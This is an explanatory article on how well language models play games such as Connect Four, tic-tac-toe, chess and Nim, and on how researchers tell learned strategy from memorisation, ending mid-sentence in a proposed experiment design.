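There are fewer than 20,000 ways to fill in a tic-tac-toe grid, and a computer can follow every game to its end almost instantly. In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column, and the first player to line up four wins. The game has about 4.5 trillion positions, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) worked out the result of every position in 47 hours on a single processor core. The first player can always win by starting in the centre, though the best defence can delay the win until the 41st of 42 possible moves.

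The main danger in Connect Four is a double threat. In this position, O is to move:

```
1 2 3 4 5 6 7
. . . . . . .
. . . O . . .
. . X X . . .
```

Neither player has three in a line yet, but O has to play in column 2 or column 5 now to stop X from winning. If O plays on top of column 3 instead, X plays in column 5 and has three discs in a row with a free cell at each end. O can block column 2 or column 6, but X then wins by playing in the other. To see this, O has to look four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player).

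Chess has an estimated 10⁴⁷ positions (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025, *ChessArena*), too many for a complete table. Chess players calculate forced sequences too, but most lines don't end in a clear result, so a player has to judge, for instance, whether an exposed king matters more than an extra pawn. Chess engines do this with an evaluation function, which estimates who is winning in a given position.

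### Mistakes in tic-tac-toe

In their August 2026 tests, Rada and Lisý also had the same nine models each play 100 games of tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, so the best possible result was a draw.

| Model | Per-move optimality | Draws | Losses | Illegal or unreadable moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 76 | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 84 | 16 | 0 |
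| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |

As in Nim, the per-move scores look better than the game results. The published intervals imply that only about two moves per game counted toward the score, so GPT-5 nano's 88% (95% interval 83–92%) amounts to about 24 mistakes in 200 moves, and it failed to draw 24 games.

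Rada and Lisý describe the last three models, their frontier tier, as near-optimal. That description fits Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GLM-5.2 lost nine games, as many as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from their weakest tier. GLM-5.2 did win every winnable game of Nim against a perfect player. Rada and Lisý suggest that applying a known formula, as in Nim, is easier for these models than reasoning about threats and blocks on a board.

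Unfamiliar positions may add to the difficulty. GPT-OSS 120B made an illegal or unreadable move in 23 of its 100 games against MCTS, the tree-search program, compared with 8 against the perfect player. MCTS is the weaker opponent, but its occasional errors lead to unusual positions, which may be rare in the model's training data.

### Ten moves of Connect Four

The frontier models did much worse at Connect Four, where they lost every game to MCTS, which used 5,000 simulations to choose a move.

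| Model | Wins (95% interval) | Average number of its own moves (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 (0–28%) | 10.9 (6.9–14.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 (0–28%) | 13.9 (11.0–16.8) |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 (0–28%) | 6.2 (3.7–8.7) |

Ten games are too few to rule out a true win rate of 25% for any one model. Pooling all 30 games lowers the upper limit to about 11%, so the models are clearly weaker than this opponent, which Rada and Lisý call moderate.

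The models made 10.3 moves per game on average, while each player would make at least 20 if both played perfectly. Rada and Lisý conclude that the models already fail in the opening phase. That is plausible, especially for GLM-5.2, but we can't tell from a game's length when the model made its losing mistake. The models also moved second in half of the games, and the second player always loses against perfect play. Researchers could use Böck's 89.6 GB table of results to find the decisive mistake in each game.

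### Searching widely but not deeply

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how far ahead models think in a related game, a version of four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board where players can put a piece in any empty cell. In a tournament, 27 models played 1,404 games, and complete written reasoning was available for 14 of the models. GPT-5 converted each of 9,696 pieces of reasoning into a tree of the moves the playing model had considered.

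The deepest line a model wrote down averaged between 1 and 3.5 plies, depending on the model. Earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 plies ahead in the same game, but it inferred this from their moves rather than from written lines. Models that considered more first moves won more often. After the researchers controlled for the number of first moves, looking deeper made no measurable difference.

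Chen and colleagues also tested whether the deeper lines influenced the choice of move. If a move leads to a position with a value of +3, but the model writes down a reply that lowers the value to −5, a player who uses the whole tree should value the move at −5, while a myopic player would still value it at +3. They fitted both kinds of player to each model's moves, and the myopic player predicted the moves better for every model. When the two predictions differed, the myopic player's was right 1,236 times and the full-tree player's 512 times.

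This resembles the belief-action gap, since the models wrote down relevant consequences and then seemed not to act on them. The full-tree player may also predict badly because it treats the few replies a model happened to write down as the only ones that matter, which a sensible player wouldn't do. But when Chen and colleagues removed parts of the reasoning, the choice of move depended mostly on the shallow parts, which supports their interpretation.

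### How well current models play chess

Chess results usually take the form of Elo ratings. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, that player should score on average

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 400 points means a score of about 91%. Ratings are comparable only if they use the same scale.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tied its ratings to those on Lichess, a popular chess website. In its October 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201, GPT-5.6-Sol 2071 and GPT-5.6-Luna 1822. The median Grandmaster's blitz rating on the site is 2730. Each model played 32 games against eight engines. Even with evenly matched opponents, 32 decisive games give a margin of error of about 120 points either way, so the order of the first two models is uncertain. Newer models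 have come out since and may be stronger.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a public platform run by Kaggle, rates models on a scale that sets the weakest to 0. Its results for models available in February 2026 come from 40 games between each pair. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 1325 (95% interval 1217–1428), followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 1297, o3 with 1009 and GPT-5.2 with 933. Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro led a different public leaderboard, which covered 265 models, with a rating of 1869.

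In the *Game Arena* matches, the models were roughly level in the opening, and the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middlegame. Illegal moves also came mainly in the later stages. Weaker models such as DeepSeek V3.2 needed more than five retries per game, often more than ten, while the best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that memorised openings help the models at first. Starting each game from one of 20 common openings barely changed the ranking, but those openings are only two plies long and still familiar.

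Current models may still lose games by making illegal moves. *chessbench-llm-failures* (2026), a polemical summary of another leaderboard from July 2026, reports that the best model, GPT-5.4, forfeited up to 8.5% of its games this way. It gives little detail about how the games were played.

Strength at chess doesn't carry over reliably to other games. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best chess player on the platform, lost money at poker, while GPT-5.2 won the most. Decent chess also doesn't require written reasoning. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) notes that an older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at an estimated 1700 Elo just by predicting the next move. A chess network from Google DeepMind reached 2895 on Lichess without any search. Both must have learned to recognise good moves from the position alone.

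### Training on single chess positions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. The prompt gave the position and a list of legal moves. The model reasoned, chose one move and received a reward.

The researchers compared two rewards for a chosen move $\hat a$ in position $s$:

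$$r_{\text{sparse}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\hat a=a^\star\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad r_{\text{dense}}=Q(s,\hat a).$$

The sparse reward is given only for the best move, $a^\star$. The dense reward is the estimated chance of winning after the chosen move. The estimate comes from a chess network trained on 15 billion moves scored by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines.

Suppose a model tries four moves with winning chances of 55%, 40%, 30% and 15%, none of which is the best move available. The sparse reward is 0 for all four, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. With the dense reward, their relative scores are about +1.4, +0.3, −0.3 and −1.4, so training makes the better moves more likely. $Q$ also depends on the opponent's possible replies, so the model gets some information about a move's consequences even though it never plays past that move.

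Dense rewards generally worked better than sparse ones, which failed completely with two of the three models. But every model levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved, while a chess model rated 1800 solves 66.5%. Training the two larger models first on 1,000 examples of o3's reasoning made their analysis more thorough but didn't get them past this level, and Llama 3.1 scored lower than it did without this step.

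Hwang and colleagues then tested how much chess the untrained models knew. In one task, the models saw a position and one to five moves, and had to give the resulting position. All six models tested scored 0.0%. In the other, they had to pick the better of two moves. The versions trained to follow instructions got 52–54% right, barely better than chance.

The researchers hypothesize that the models' pre-training included too little chess, and that reinforcement learning can't supply the missing knowledge. By contrast, pre-training usually includes a great deal of mathematics.

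The first task is a severe test because one wrong character in the description of the board makes the whole answer wrong. It is still relevant because a model that can't update a board can't follow its own analysis. The experiment didn't vary the amount of chess in pre-training, so it can't show that this amount caused the ceiling. Other possible causes include the small training set and the size of the models.

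Hwang and colleagues also tested only puzzle-solving, not full games, which is common in this field. Of 13 papers on chess language models surveyed in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), five estimated playing strength and the other eight reported no games.

### Varying what the model knows beforehand

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained chess-only language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on different amounts of human play from Lichess. They then trained models of four sizes on puzzles, first with SFT and then with GRPO. The models reasoned in chess moves instead of English. The reward was stricter than Hwang and colleagues' sparse reward, because the model earned nothing unless every move in the solution was right.

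The researchers summarise the results with a formula for the puzzle score $R$:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$L$ is the model's error in predicting human moves at the end of pre-training, and $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of compute, so $f(L)$ is the score at that amount. The function $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, and it depends on the model's size $N$ and the amount of pre-training data $T$.

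Models that were better at predicting human moves solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with an absolute rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. More pre-training data also made the score rise faster during reinforcement learning. This is good evidence for the main part of Hwang and colleagues' hypothesis, that prior knowledge limits what training on positions can achieve. However, the formula covers only the stage before scores level off, so it doesn't show the maximum score a model can reach.

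The results also count against the stronger claim that reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model already does. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves more often than on easy ones.

A model can still occasionally produce a move to which it assigns a low probability. If it produces the right move once in 50 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of including that move, which GRPO can then reward. If it produces the move once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is only 0.16%. So pre-training may matter partly because it makes good moves common enough to appear during training.

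After reinforcement learning, the models considered more and better alternatives, but their longest lines stayed about the same length, and they still had difficulty with continuations of more than five moves. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in general language models, so it may be a common result of rewarding only the final choice.

Shen and colleagues trained their models only on chess, which keeps other knowledge from confounding the comparison but leaves open how far the result applies to a general model. They repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model pre-trained mostly on mathematics, and longer pre-training again led to higher scores and faster improvement.

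### Rules, board, judgement and search

Chess knowledge covers several abilities, which Liu, He and colleagues tested separately. They also trained Qwen3-8B, first by SFT on discussions of chess, then by SFT on selected play from their own matches, and finally by GRPO with rewards based on Stockfish's analysis of the model's moves. A "top" move is one of Stockfish's three best. All figures except the ratings are percentages.

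| Test | Untrained | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the piece on a given square | 36.0 | 70.5 | 79.0 |
| Finds that piece's legal moves | 18.8 | 45.3 | 50.1 |
| Plays a legal move, without a list | 9.8 | 66.3 | 87.6 |
| Plays a top move, without a list | 2.1 | 13.3 | 20.2 |
| Plays a top move, with a list of legal moves | 13.4 | 23.4 | 40.2 |
| Rating in full games, with a list | 1335 | 1612 | 1776 |

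The untrained model had little knowledge of the rules. Even with a list of legal moves, it chose a top move slightly less often than a random player (14.8%), and its rating was below the random player's 1524. SFT gave it much of the ability it needed to read the board and play legally. GRPO then improved its choice of moves, mainly when it was given the list.

Training on chess therefore improved play in whole games. The total gain of 441 points is large, but the share due to GRPO is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the rating after SFT (1501–1721) and the final rating (1593–1959) overlap. The improvement fits the idea that models need knowledge first, though there was no comparison model without the chess discussions. The final model solved only 10.5% of puzzles, compared with 55.6% for o3.

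The list seems to improve the model's choice of moves as well as prevent illegal ones. Of the final model's legal moves, 43% were top moves with the list and 23% without it. The list may have helped the model notice moves it would otherwise have missed.

A model can also know the rules but lose track of the board. Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, was almost perfect at finding a piece's legal moves when it could see the position. In "blindfold" games, where it had to reconstruct the position from earlier moves, only 43.6% of its moves were legal, down from 90.7% when it was shown the position. For o3, the figure fell from 98.0% to 86.9%. Single-position exercises show the board every time, so they give little practice in keeping track of it.

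No model in these 2025 tests beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur play and is rated about 1600 on Lichess. The later Lichess-based ratings suggest that the best general models are now stronger.

The clearest evidence about judging positions comes from Bhaskar and colleagues' model, Queen. They connected a general 3-billion-parameter language model, which had little or no chess training, to a chess network that plays at a near-superhuman level, giving the language model access to the network's internal activations. They first trained the language model on questions about the current board and positions up to eight moves later, then on explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol. At that point, Queen's rating was 1782.

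When the researchers replaced the chess network with a written list of the pieces but kept the practice questions, the rating fell to 514, the same rating they gave another model that lost all 32 of its games. The share of tactical puzzles in which the language model avoided a serious mistake on its first move fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. The list contained the same information about the board, so the model was missing what the network had learned about chess. Keeping the network but skipping the practice questions also gave a rating of 514, so the language model needed training to use what the network had learned.

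Bhaskar and colleagues then improved Queen's foresight without having it search during play. In each round, Queen explained a position, named three promising moves, and explained the position after each. Another language model combined these explanations into a better explanation of the original position, and the researchers trained Queen on the result. This resembles backward induction, because judgements of later positions improve the judgement of an earlier one. After seven rounds, Queen's rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the median Grandmaster's.

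Queen learned from explanations of individual positions, yet it improved in full games. One likely reason is that some of the positions came from its own games against Stockfish, so it trained on the kinds of position its moves led to. Stockfish also supplied a good move when all three of the model's suggestions were mistakes, and filtered out explanations that made the analysis worse. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the version without the chess network only before these seven rounds, so we don't know how well a model that started without the network's chess knowledge could play after the same training.

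## Telling a learned strategy from a memorised answer

Queen's rating is good evidence that training improved its play, but it can't be used to determine whether the model works out good moves or has memorised them. Zhou and colleagues argue that memorised patterns can't explain Recon's gains, partly because its Nim score didn't change. But that only rules out a memorised solution to Nim, since a model could memorise something useful about poker or negotiation without improving at Nim.

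### Four sources of a good move

In ordinary Nim, whoever takes the last object wins. With piles of 2 and 5, the only winning move is to take three from the larger pile, leaving 2 and 2. A model might find this move because it has memorised the position. It might correctly apply a memorised rule, such as making the Nim-sum 0. It might work backwards from the end of play, a general method that requires only the game's rules. Or it might tend to take slightly more than half of the largest pile, which happens to be right here.

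Since all four lead to the same move, we have to change the game to tell them apart. We could use Wythoff's game, in which a player may also take the same number from both piles. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) uses it as a relative of Nim with a different winning rule. In this game, leaving 2 and 2 loses, because the opponent can take everything. The winning move is to take four, leaving 2 and 1.

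| Source of the move | Same game, reworded as dimming two lamps | Wythoff's game, piles of 2 and 5 | Ordinary Nim, piles of 23 and 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered position | Fails unless the model translates it back | Takes 3 and loses | Has nothing to recall |
| Remembered rule | Works if the model recognises Nim | Takes 3 and loses | Takes 35 and wins |
| Working backwards | Works | Takes 4 and wins | Works in principle, but there are 1,416 positions |
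| Habit | Probably still works | Takes 3 and loses | Takes 30 and loses |

The last column shows why failure on a bigger game is not always a sign of memorisation. A model that reasons soundly from the rules may run out of space before reaching an answer, while one that remembers a formula may answer easily. A model may also combine recall and reasoning, for instance by remembering an opening and calculating the ending.

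### Disguising the game

Rada and Lisý tested nine models on disguised versions of tic-tac-toe with the same tree of moves. The mildest, "hidden", drops the game's name and replaces X and O with B and W. In "magic square", players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a grid in which every line adds up to 15:

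```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

The "plus 5" version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30. The "story" version turns the magic square into a race to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

In the table, the first figure is the percentage of moves that were optimal against a perfect opponent, and the second is the percentage of reasoning summaries that named tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Standard | Hidden | Magic square | Plus 5 | Story |
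|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 / 83.0 | 88.8 / 93.1 | 78.5 / 42.4 | 84.4 / 48.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 / 99.8 | 99.1 / 92.2 | 99.1 / 25.6 | 70.3 / 18.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 88.7 / 94.4 | 90.1 / 95.1 | 77.9 / 53.9 | 83.5 / 73.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 92.3 / 36.4 | 96.7 / 58.8 | 97.1 / 58.1 | 95.3 / 85.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 / 99.1 | 100 / 83.1 | 99.5 / 41.4 | 100 / 75.6 |
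| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 / 100 | 100 / 99.6 | 98.6 / 63.3 | 72.1 / 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 / 49.4 | 100 / 58.0 | 99.5 / 43.5 | 99.1 / 71.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 / 97.6 | 100 / 99.3 | 100 / 82.7 | 100 / 97.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 / 42.2 | 100 / 91.0 | 93.7 / 27.7 | 95.9 / 76.4 |

Rada and Lisý describe performance as largely unchanged. That fits most of the results in the table, though two models lost 23 and 25 points on the story version. If the models could only match familiar boards, their scores should have collapsed.

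Stable scores don't rule out recall, however, because a model can recognise the game, translate the position back into a grid and remember the answer. The magic square is a famous puzzle, and the models played it slightly better than ordinary tic-tac-toe. They also wrote more when the disguise was harder. GPT-5 nano's average output per move rose from about 7,200 tokens in the standard game to 15,500 in the story version, as we'd expect if it was translating. The naming rates are lower bounds on recognition, since a model can recognise a game without naming it.

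Some habits would also carry over to the magic square. If the opponent opens in a corner, the only safe reply is the centre. The magic square has even numbers in its corners and 5 in its centre, so a player who always takes the middle number when it is free would make this reply without understanding why.

Rada and Lisý acknowledge that they can't rule out that the models recognise the game and then recall how to play it. But they argue that faulty recall doesn't explain the models' mistakes, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in only a quarter of its "plus 5" summaries and still played almost perfectly. This is good evidence about that model and that disguise, but on the story version, the two models that named the game least often were also the two whose play got much worse. Comparing each model's moves when it named the game with its moves when it didn't would be more informative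 than comparing averages.

The disguised versions of misère Nim gave similar results. One replaced the piles with light bulbs that players dim, another had characters fleeing across a grid, and a third had players add stones up to a target instead of removing them. The adding version lowered scores the most, but every model still scored at least 91.7%. GPT-5.4 named Nim in only 76% of its summaries of that version but scored 100%, and GLM-5.2 named it in only 71% but scored 99.2%.

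### Scrambling the names in formal rules

In the field of general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and has to play it. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the formal rules of 35 games. They asked the models to do tasks such as working out the exact state of a game after five moves, rather than to play well.

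The researchers then replaced the meaningful names in the rules, such as "cell" and "capture", but kept the logic the same. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on the five-move task.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered terms | Unrelated dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
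| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

GPT-OSS 120B lost about four fifths of its exact answers or more, although Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild. Their description fits the Gemini models on a measure that gives partial credit. Unrelated dictionary words caused the largest decline, probably because their usual meanings interfered with the rules.

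The best model still got more than half of the answers right with every kind of scrambling, so it can follow rules without familiar names. We can't tell why the names helped. They may have reminded the models of known games or made long rules easier to follow.

### Changing a rule

Changing a rule so that the old answer becomes wrong is a stronger test, because a model that relies on recall then makes a particular mistake. Świechowski and colleagues found an accidental example in a trading game called "farmers". The written rules don't say that a player who buys or grows a new commodity loses the one they already hold, though a reader might expect them to. The Gemini models applied this missing rule anyway when working out the next state, and so gave wrong answers. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked directly whether the rules contained mistakes.

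A deliberate test has to use positions where the rule change alters the winning move. With piles of 2 and 5, switching from ordinary to misère Nim leaves the winning move the same, so a model that ignored the change would still pass. Switching to Wythoff's game does change the winning move, but that game is more than a century old and a model may also remember its formula, so an invented rule would be safer.

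Some games may also have no short rule to learn. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* describes how to write strategies directly into a network's weights. A compact circuit was enough for Nim, but Wythoff's game needed a table that grows with the size of the piles. A model that fails after a rule change may therefore be facing a harder game, or it may have missed the new rule. Asking it to list the legal moves first would help identify whether it missed the rule.

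### Generating new games

A model can't memorise the solution to a game that didn't exist during its training. Shadarevian and colleagues built GENSTRAT, a program that creates two-player card games from a random seed. Each game combines features such as betting, auctions, hidden cards and simultaneous choices. In one example, each player gets three cards from an eight-card deck and can peek at an opponent's card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. If either player holds a pair, both later choose simultaneously between "press", "hold" and "bluff".

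The generator rejects games that are too long or too lopsided under random play. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 seeds, and the researchers chose 50 games that differed widely. Nine models played in April and May 2026 and three more in September, for a total of 40,412 matches. The models played each deal twice with the seats swapped, which reduces the effect of lucky cards.

GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above the average model, but its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro is within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 chips per game below average. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as large on the eight hardest games as on all 50, or 1.35 times after adjusting for the games' different stakes. The stronger models' advantage was greatest in games where the best action depends heavily on what happens later in the deal.

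The results carried over to other games. The researchers predicted the models' strengths on ten new games before any match, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results. They also built six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The models' combined results on these six had a correlation of 0.95 with the original ranking, and the correlation stayed high after the researchers controlled for a general leaderboard of chatbot quality.

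On 27 games small enough to solve, the five frontier models tested broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. Memorised solutions can't explain this result, but the models may still have used general knowledge of poker, such as when a bluff makes sense. Shadarevian and colleagues say they don't mean to exclude this kind of transfer.

A player who depends on remembered cases should also do well in some games and badly in similar ones. Shadarevian and colleagues measured this unevenness by predicting each model's strength in a game from its strength in the other 49, then calculating the typical error after removing sampling noise. On their scale, the error was 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B and between 0.08 and 0.12 for the frontier models from the spring. Llama's unevenness could come from patchy knowledge, or from misunderstanding some of the rules.

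None of this isolates the effect of single-answer training, because the twelve models differ in almost everything else too.

### Moving to rarer positions

Researchers can also keep a game's rules unchanged and test a model on positions it is unlikely to have seen. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses three sets of 500 positions. The common positions each appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The unfamiliar positions come from playing ten random moves for each side, and the random positions come from placing pieces at random on the board.

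Stockfish measured how much each move worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn. The maximum was 1,000, which was also the penalty for an illegal move. The table shows results for the models at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.2% | 14 | 2.2% | 35 |
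| Unfamiliar | 8.2% | 207 | 17.0% | 434 |
| Random | 51.6% | 729 | 72.0% | 830 |

The illegal moves are the better evidence of reliance on familiar patterns, since a bishop moves the same way in every position. Part of Claude's figure comes from notation errors, as 14.4% of its answers across all three sets weren't valid chess notation. But Pleiss and colleagues report that their findings held when they read the moves in a second notation.

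The loss figures are harder to interpret because random positions may also be more difficult. With more reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell by 77% in common positions and 65% in random ones, so the loss in random positions went from about 16 times the loss in common ones to about 25 times. Pleiss and colleagues take this higher ratio as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge. But in absolute terms, the loss fell by roughly 550 points in random positions, compared with 40 in common ones.

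The comparison engine, Lc0, was trained entirely through self-play, without human games, yet its average loss was about 14 times as large in its worst set as in its best. A large ratio is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised human games. Lc0's result doesn't prove that difficulty explains the ratio, because scattered pieces would be unusual for Lc0 too.

### Facing an opponent who punishes habits

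A model that plays from habit can seem skilled until an opponent exploits the habit. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) provides a useful design for rock-paper-scissors. It pits models against a program that reasons a fixed number of steps about the other player, and it renames the three options because models may favour a familiar word or number. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) looks for another habit, repeating a choice after a win and changing it after a loss.

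The opponent can also have a predictable habit. In Goofspiel, players bid cards to win prizes of different values. An opponent who always bids the card that matches the prize is easy to beat by bidding one higher, which wins every prize except the top one. *SAGE* (2026) reports that an ordinary language-model player did substantially worse against such an opponent, while one that kept explicit estimates of the opponent's strategy exploited the pattern. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that models adapted more slowly than people when the opponent's strategy changed partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

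Shadarevian and colleagues separated working out an opponent's strategy from responding to it. The models they tested played against programs with fixed strategies, and in some matches the rulebook fully described the program's strategy. On five solved games, where a score of 0 is the worst possible response and 1 is the best, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the description and 0.81 without it. (Scores can exceed 1 through sampling error.) Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 with it and 0.71 without. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 in both cases. A player with fixed habits would also score the same with or without the description, but Llama's margins of error are wide.

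Near-perfect replies to a newly described strategy are hard to explain as memorised answers. A poor result is harder to interpret, because a model that knows the right probabilities may still lose to an adaptive opponent if it can't randomise its moves.

### Reading the reasoning

The source of a move sometimes looks obvious from a model's written reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) sorts reasoning about new games by whether the model simulates play, compares the game to a known one such as tic-tac-toe, or attempts a mathematical solution. These categories correspond fairly well to working backwards and recall.

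A model's reasoning can also show what its strategy lacks. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) had OpenAI's o3 play Liar's Poker, a bidding game with hidden digits. The model's reasoning included expected values, but the researchers found no sign that it was adapting to the other players.

It is harder to show that the written reasoning produced the move. Shadarevian and colleagues had another model score 9,778 pieces of reasoning. Each extra point for planning ahead was associated with 0.93 more chips in games that depend most on later events than it was in other games. This is consistent with planning being helpful, but stronger models may both plan more and play better for other reasons. Okcu and colleagues' test is more convincing because they swapped the reasoning between decisions in their grid task and measured the effect.

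*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on less direct evidence. It argues that models reason in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, citing the new situations they face, their distinct styles and their sensible explanations of their choices. However, a simple rule such as copying the opponent's last move also works in new situations, and we would also expect a habit to produce a distinct, stable style.

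### Contamination and unfair comparisons

The same problem affects the single-answer tests. If a model saw the test questions during pre-training, RLVR may only make it better at retrieving the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for this by showing models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a widely used test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions, and its continuations contained the right answer for 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completion rate was 0%.

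They also trained the Qwen model with random rewards, giving each answer 1 or 0 by coin toss. Its MATH-500 score still rose noticeably. GRPO's clipping explains the rise. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the limits for a token with a probability of 0.85 are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit, and nothing pushes it back down. If it falls below 0.68, training tends to push it back up. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already strongly favours, including memorised answers. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so this bias doesn't arise.

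On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards brought no reliable gain, but correct rewards brought one large enough to raise the Qwen model's average score above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. RLVR can therefore teach a model to do more than recall answers, but showing this requires an uncontaminated test.

This matters for Recon because DeepSeek built its starting model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Recon's test questions also come from public collections. Zhou and colleagues could show the starting model part of each question and see whether it completes the rest. This check finds copied text but not paraphrases, so a clean result would make memorisation less likely but not rule it out.

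*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways to overstate a gain. Some researchers give the trained model more attempts than the untrained one. Small tests are also noisy, and changing only the random seed and sampling settings can move a score on the 30-question AIME by 3 to 5 points. When Tu and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions, one model's AIME score fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, though some models scored higher than their developers had reported.

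Training can also make a model answer more often without making it more accurate. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, while a version trained on reasoning left 102. On the questions both attempted, the original model was right 12.5% of the time and the reasoning-trained version 10.5%. The equivalent in a game is a model that makes fewer illegal moves but doesn't choose better legal moves.

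### An experiment that could settle the claim

To test whether training on textbook economics makes a model better at games because of what the economics teaches, researchers could train separate copies of Recon's starting model on economics, algebra and chemistry. Each copy would have the same teacher, number of questions and amount of training, with solutions of similar length. The starting model should also find the subjects about equally hard, so that GRPO gets a similar amount of training signal from each. Another group of copies would train on the economics questions but receive random rewards in the GRPO stage.

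The test would use 50 generated games, including markets, negotiations and card games. The researchers should draw the seeds only after training ends. Each game would have two rulebooks, one with economic terms such as "firms", "bids" and "profits", and the other with random strings as names. The opponent would be a search program, adjusted beforehand so that the starting model wins about half its matches.

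To choose the number of matches, suppose that training raises the win rate from $p_1=0.49$ to $p_2=0.56$, the gain that Zhou and colleagues reported. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs

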